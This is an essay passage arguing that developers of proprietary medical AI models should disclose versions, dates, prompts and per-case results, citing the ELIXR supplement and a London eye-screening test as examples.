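Disclosure is possible now, while access to the models depends on companies that have mostly refused it. Authors can report a version, a date and the exact instructions without asking anyone's permission, and a regulator can require a summary without deciding who may hold a model's weights. ELIXR's supplement let a reader discover that averages labelled "13 findings" almost certainly covered 11, even though nobody outside Google could run the system. The supplement will also remain available after the models it describes are gone.

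Good disclosure also makes later access to a model more useful. The London eye-screening test took years, but clinics can't easily match its results to their own software because most version numbers are missing.

"The model is proprietary" is a convincing reply from researchers who study products they do not control. Stopping them from publishing would be a mistake, because patients and doctors already use these products and somebody has to report how they behave. The reply is much weaker from a company that reports results from its own model. The company has the model, the test cases and every answer, and it can publish the answers or let a reviewer submit new cases without releasing the weights. Its reply explains why readers can't download the model, but not why an editor or a regulator should accept the headline number without the individual results behind it.
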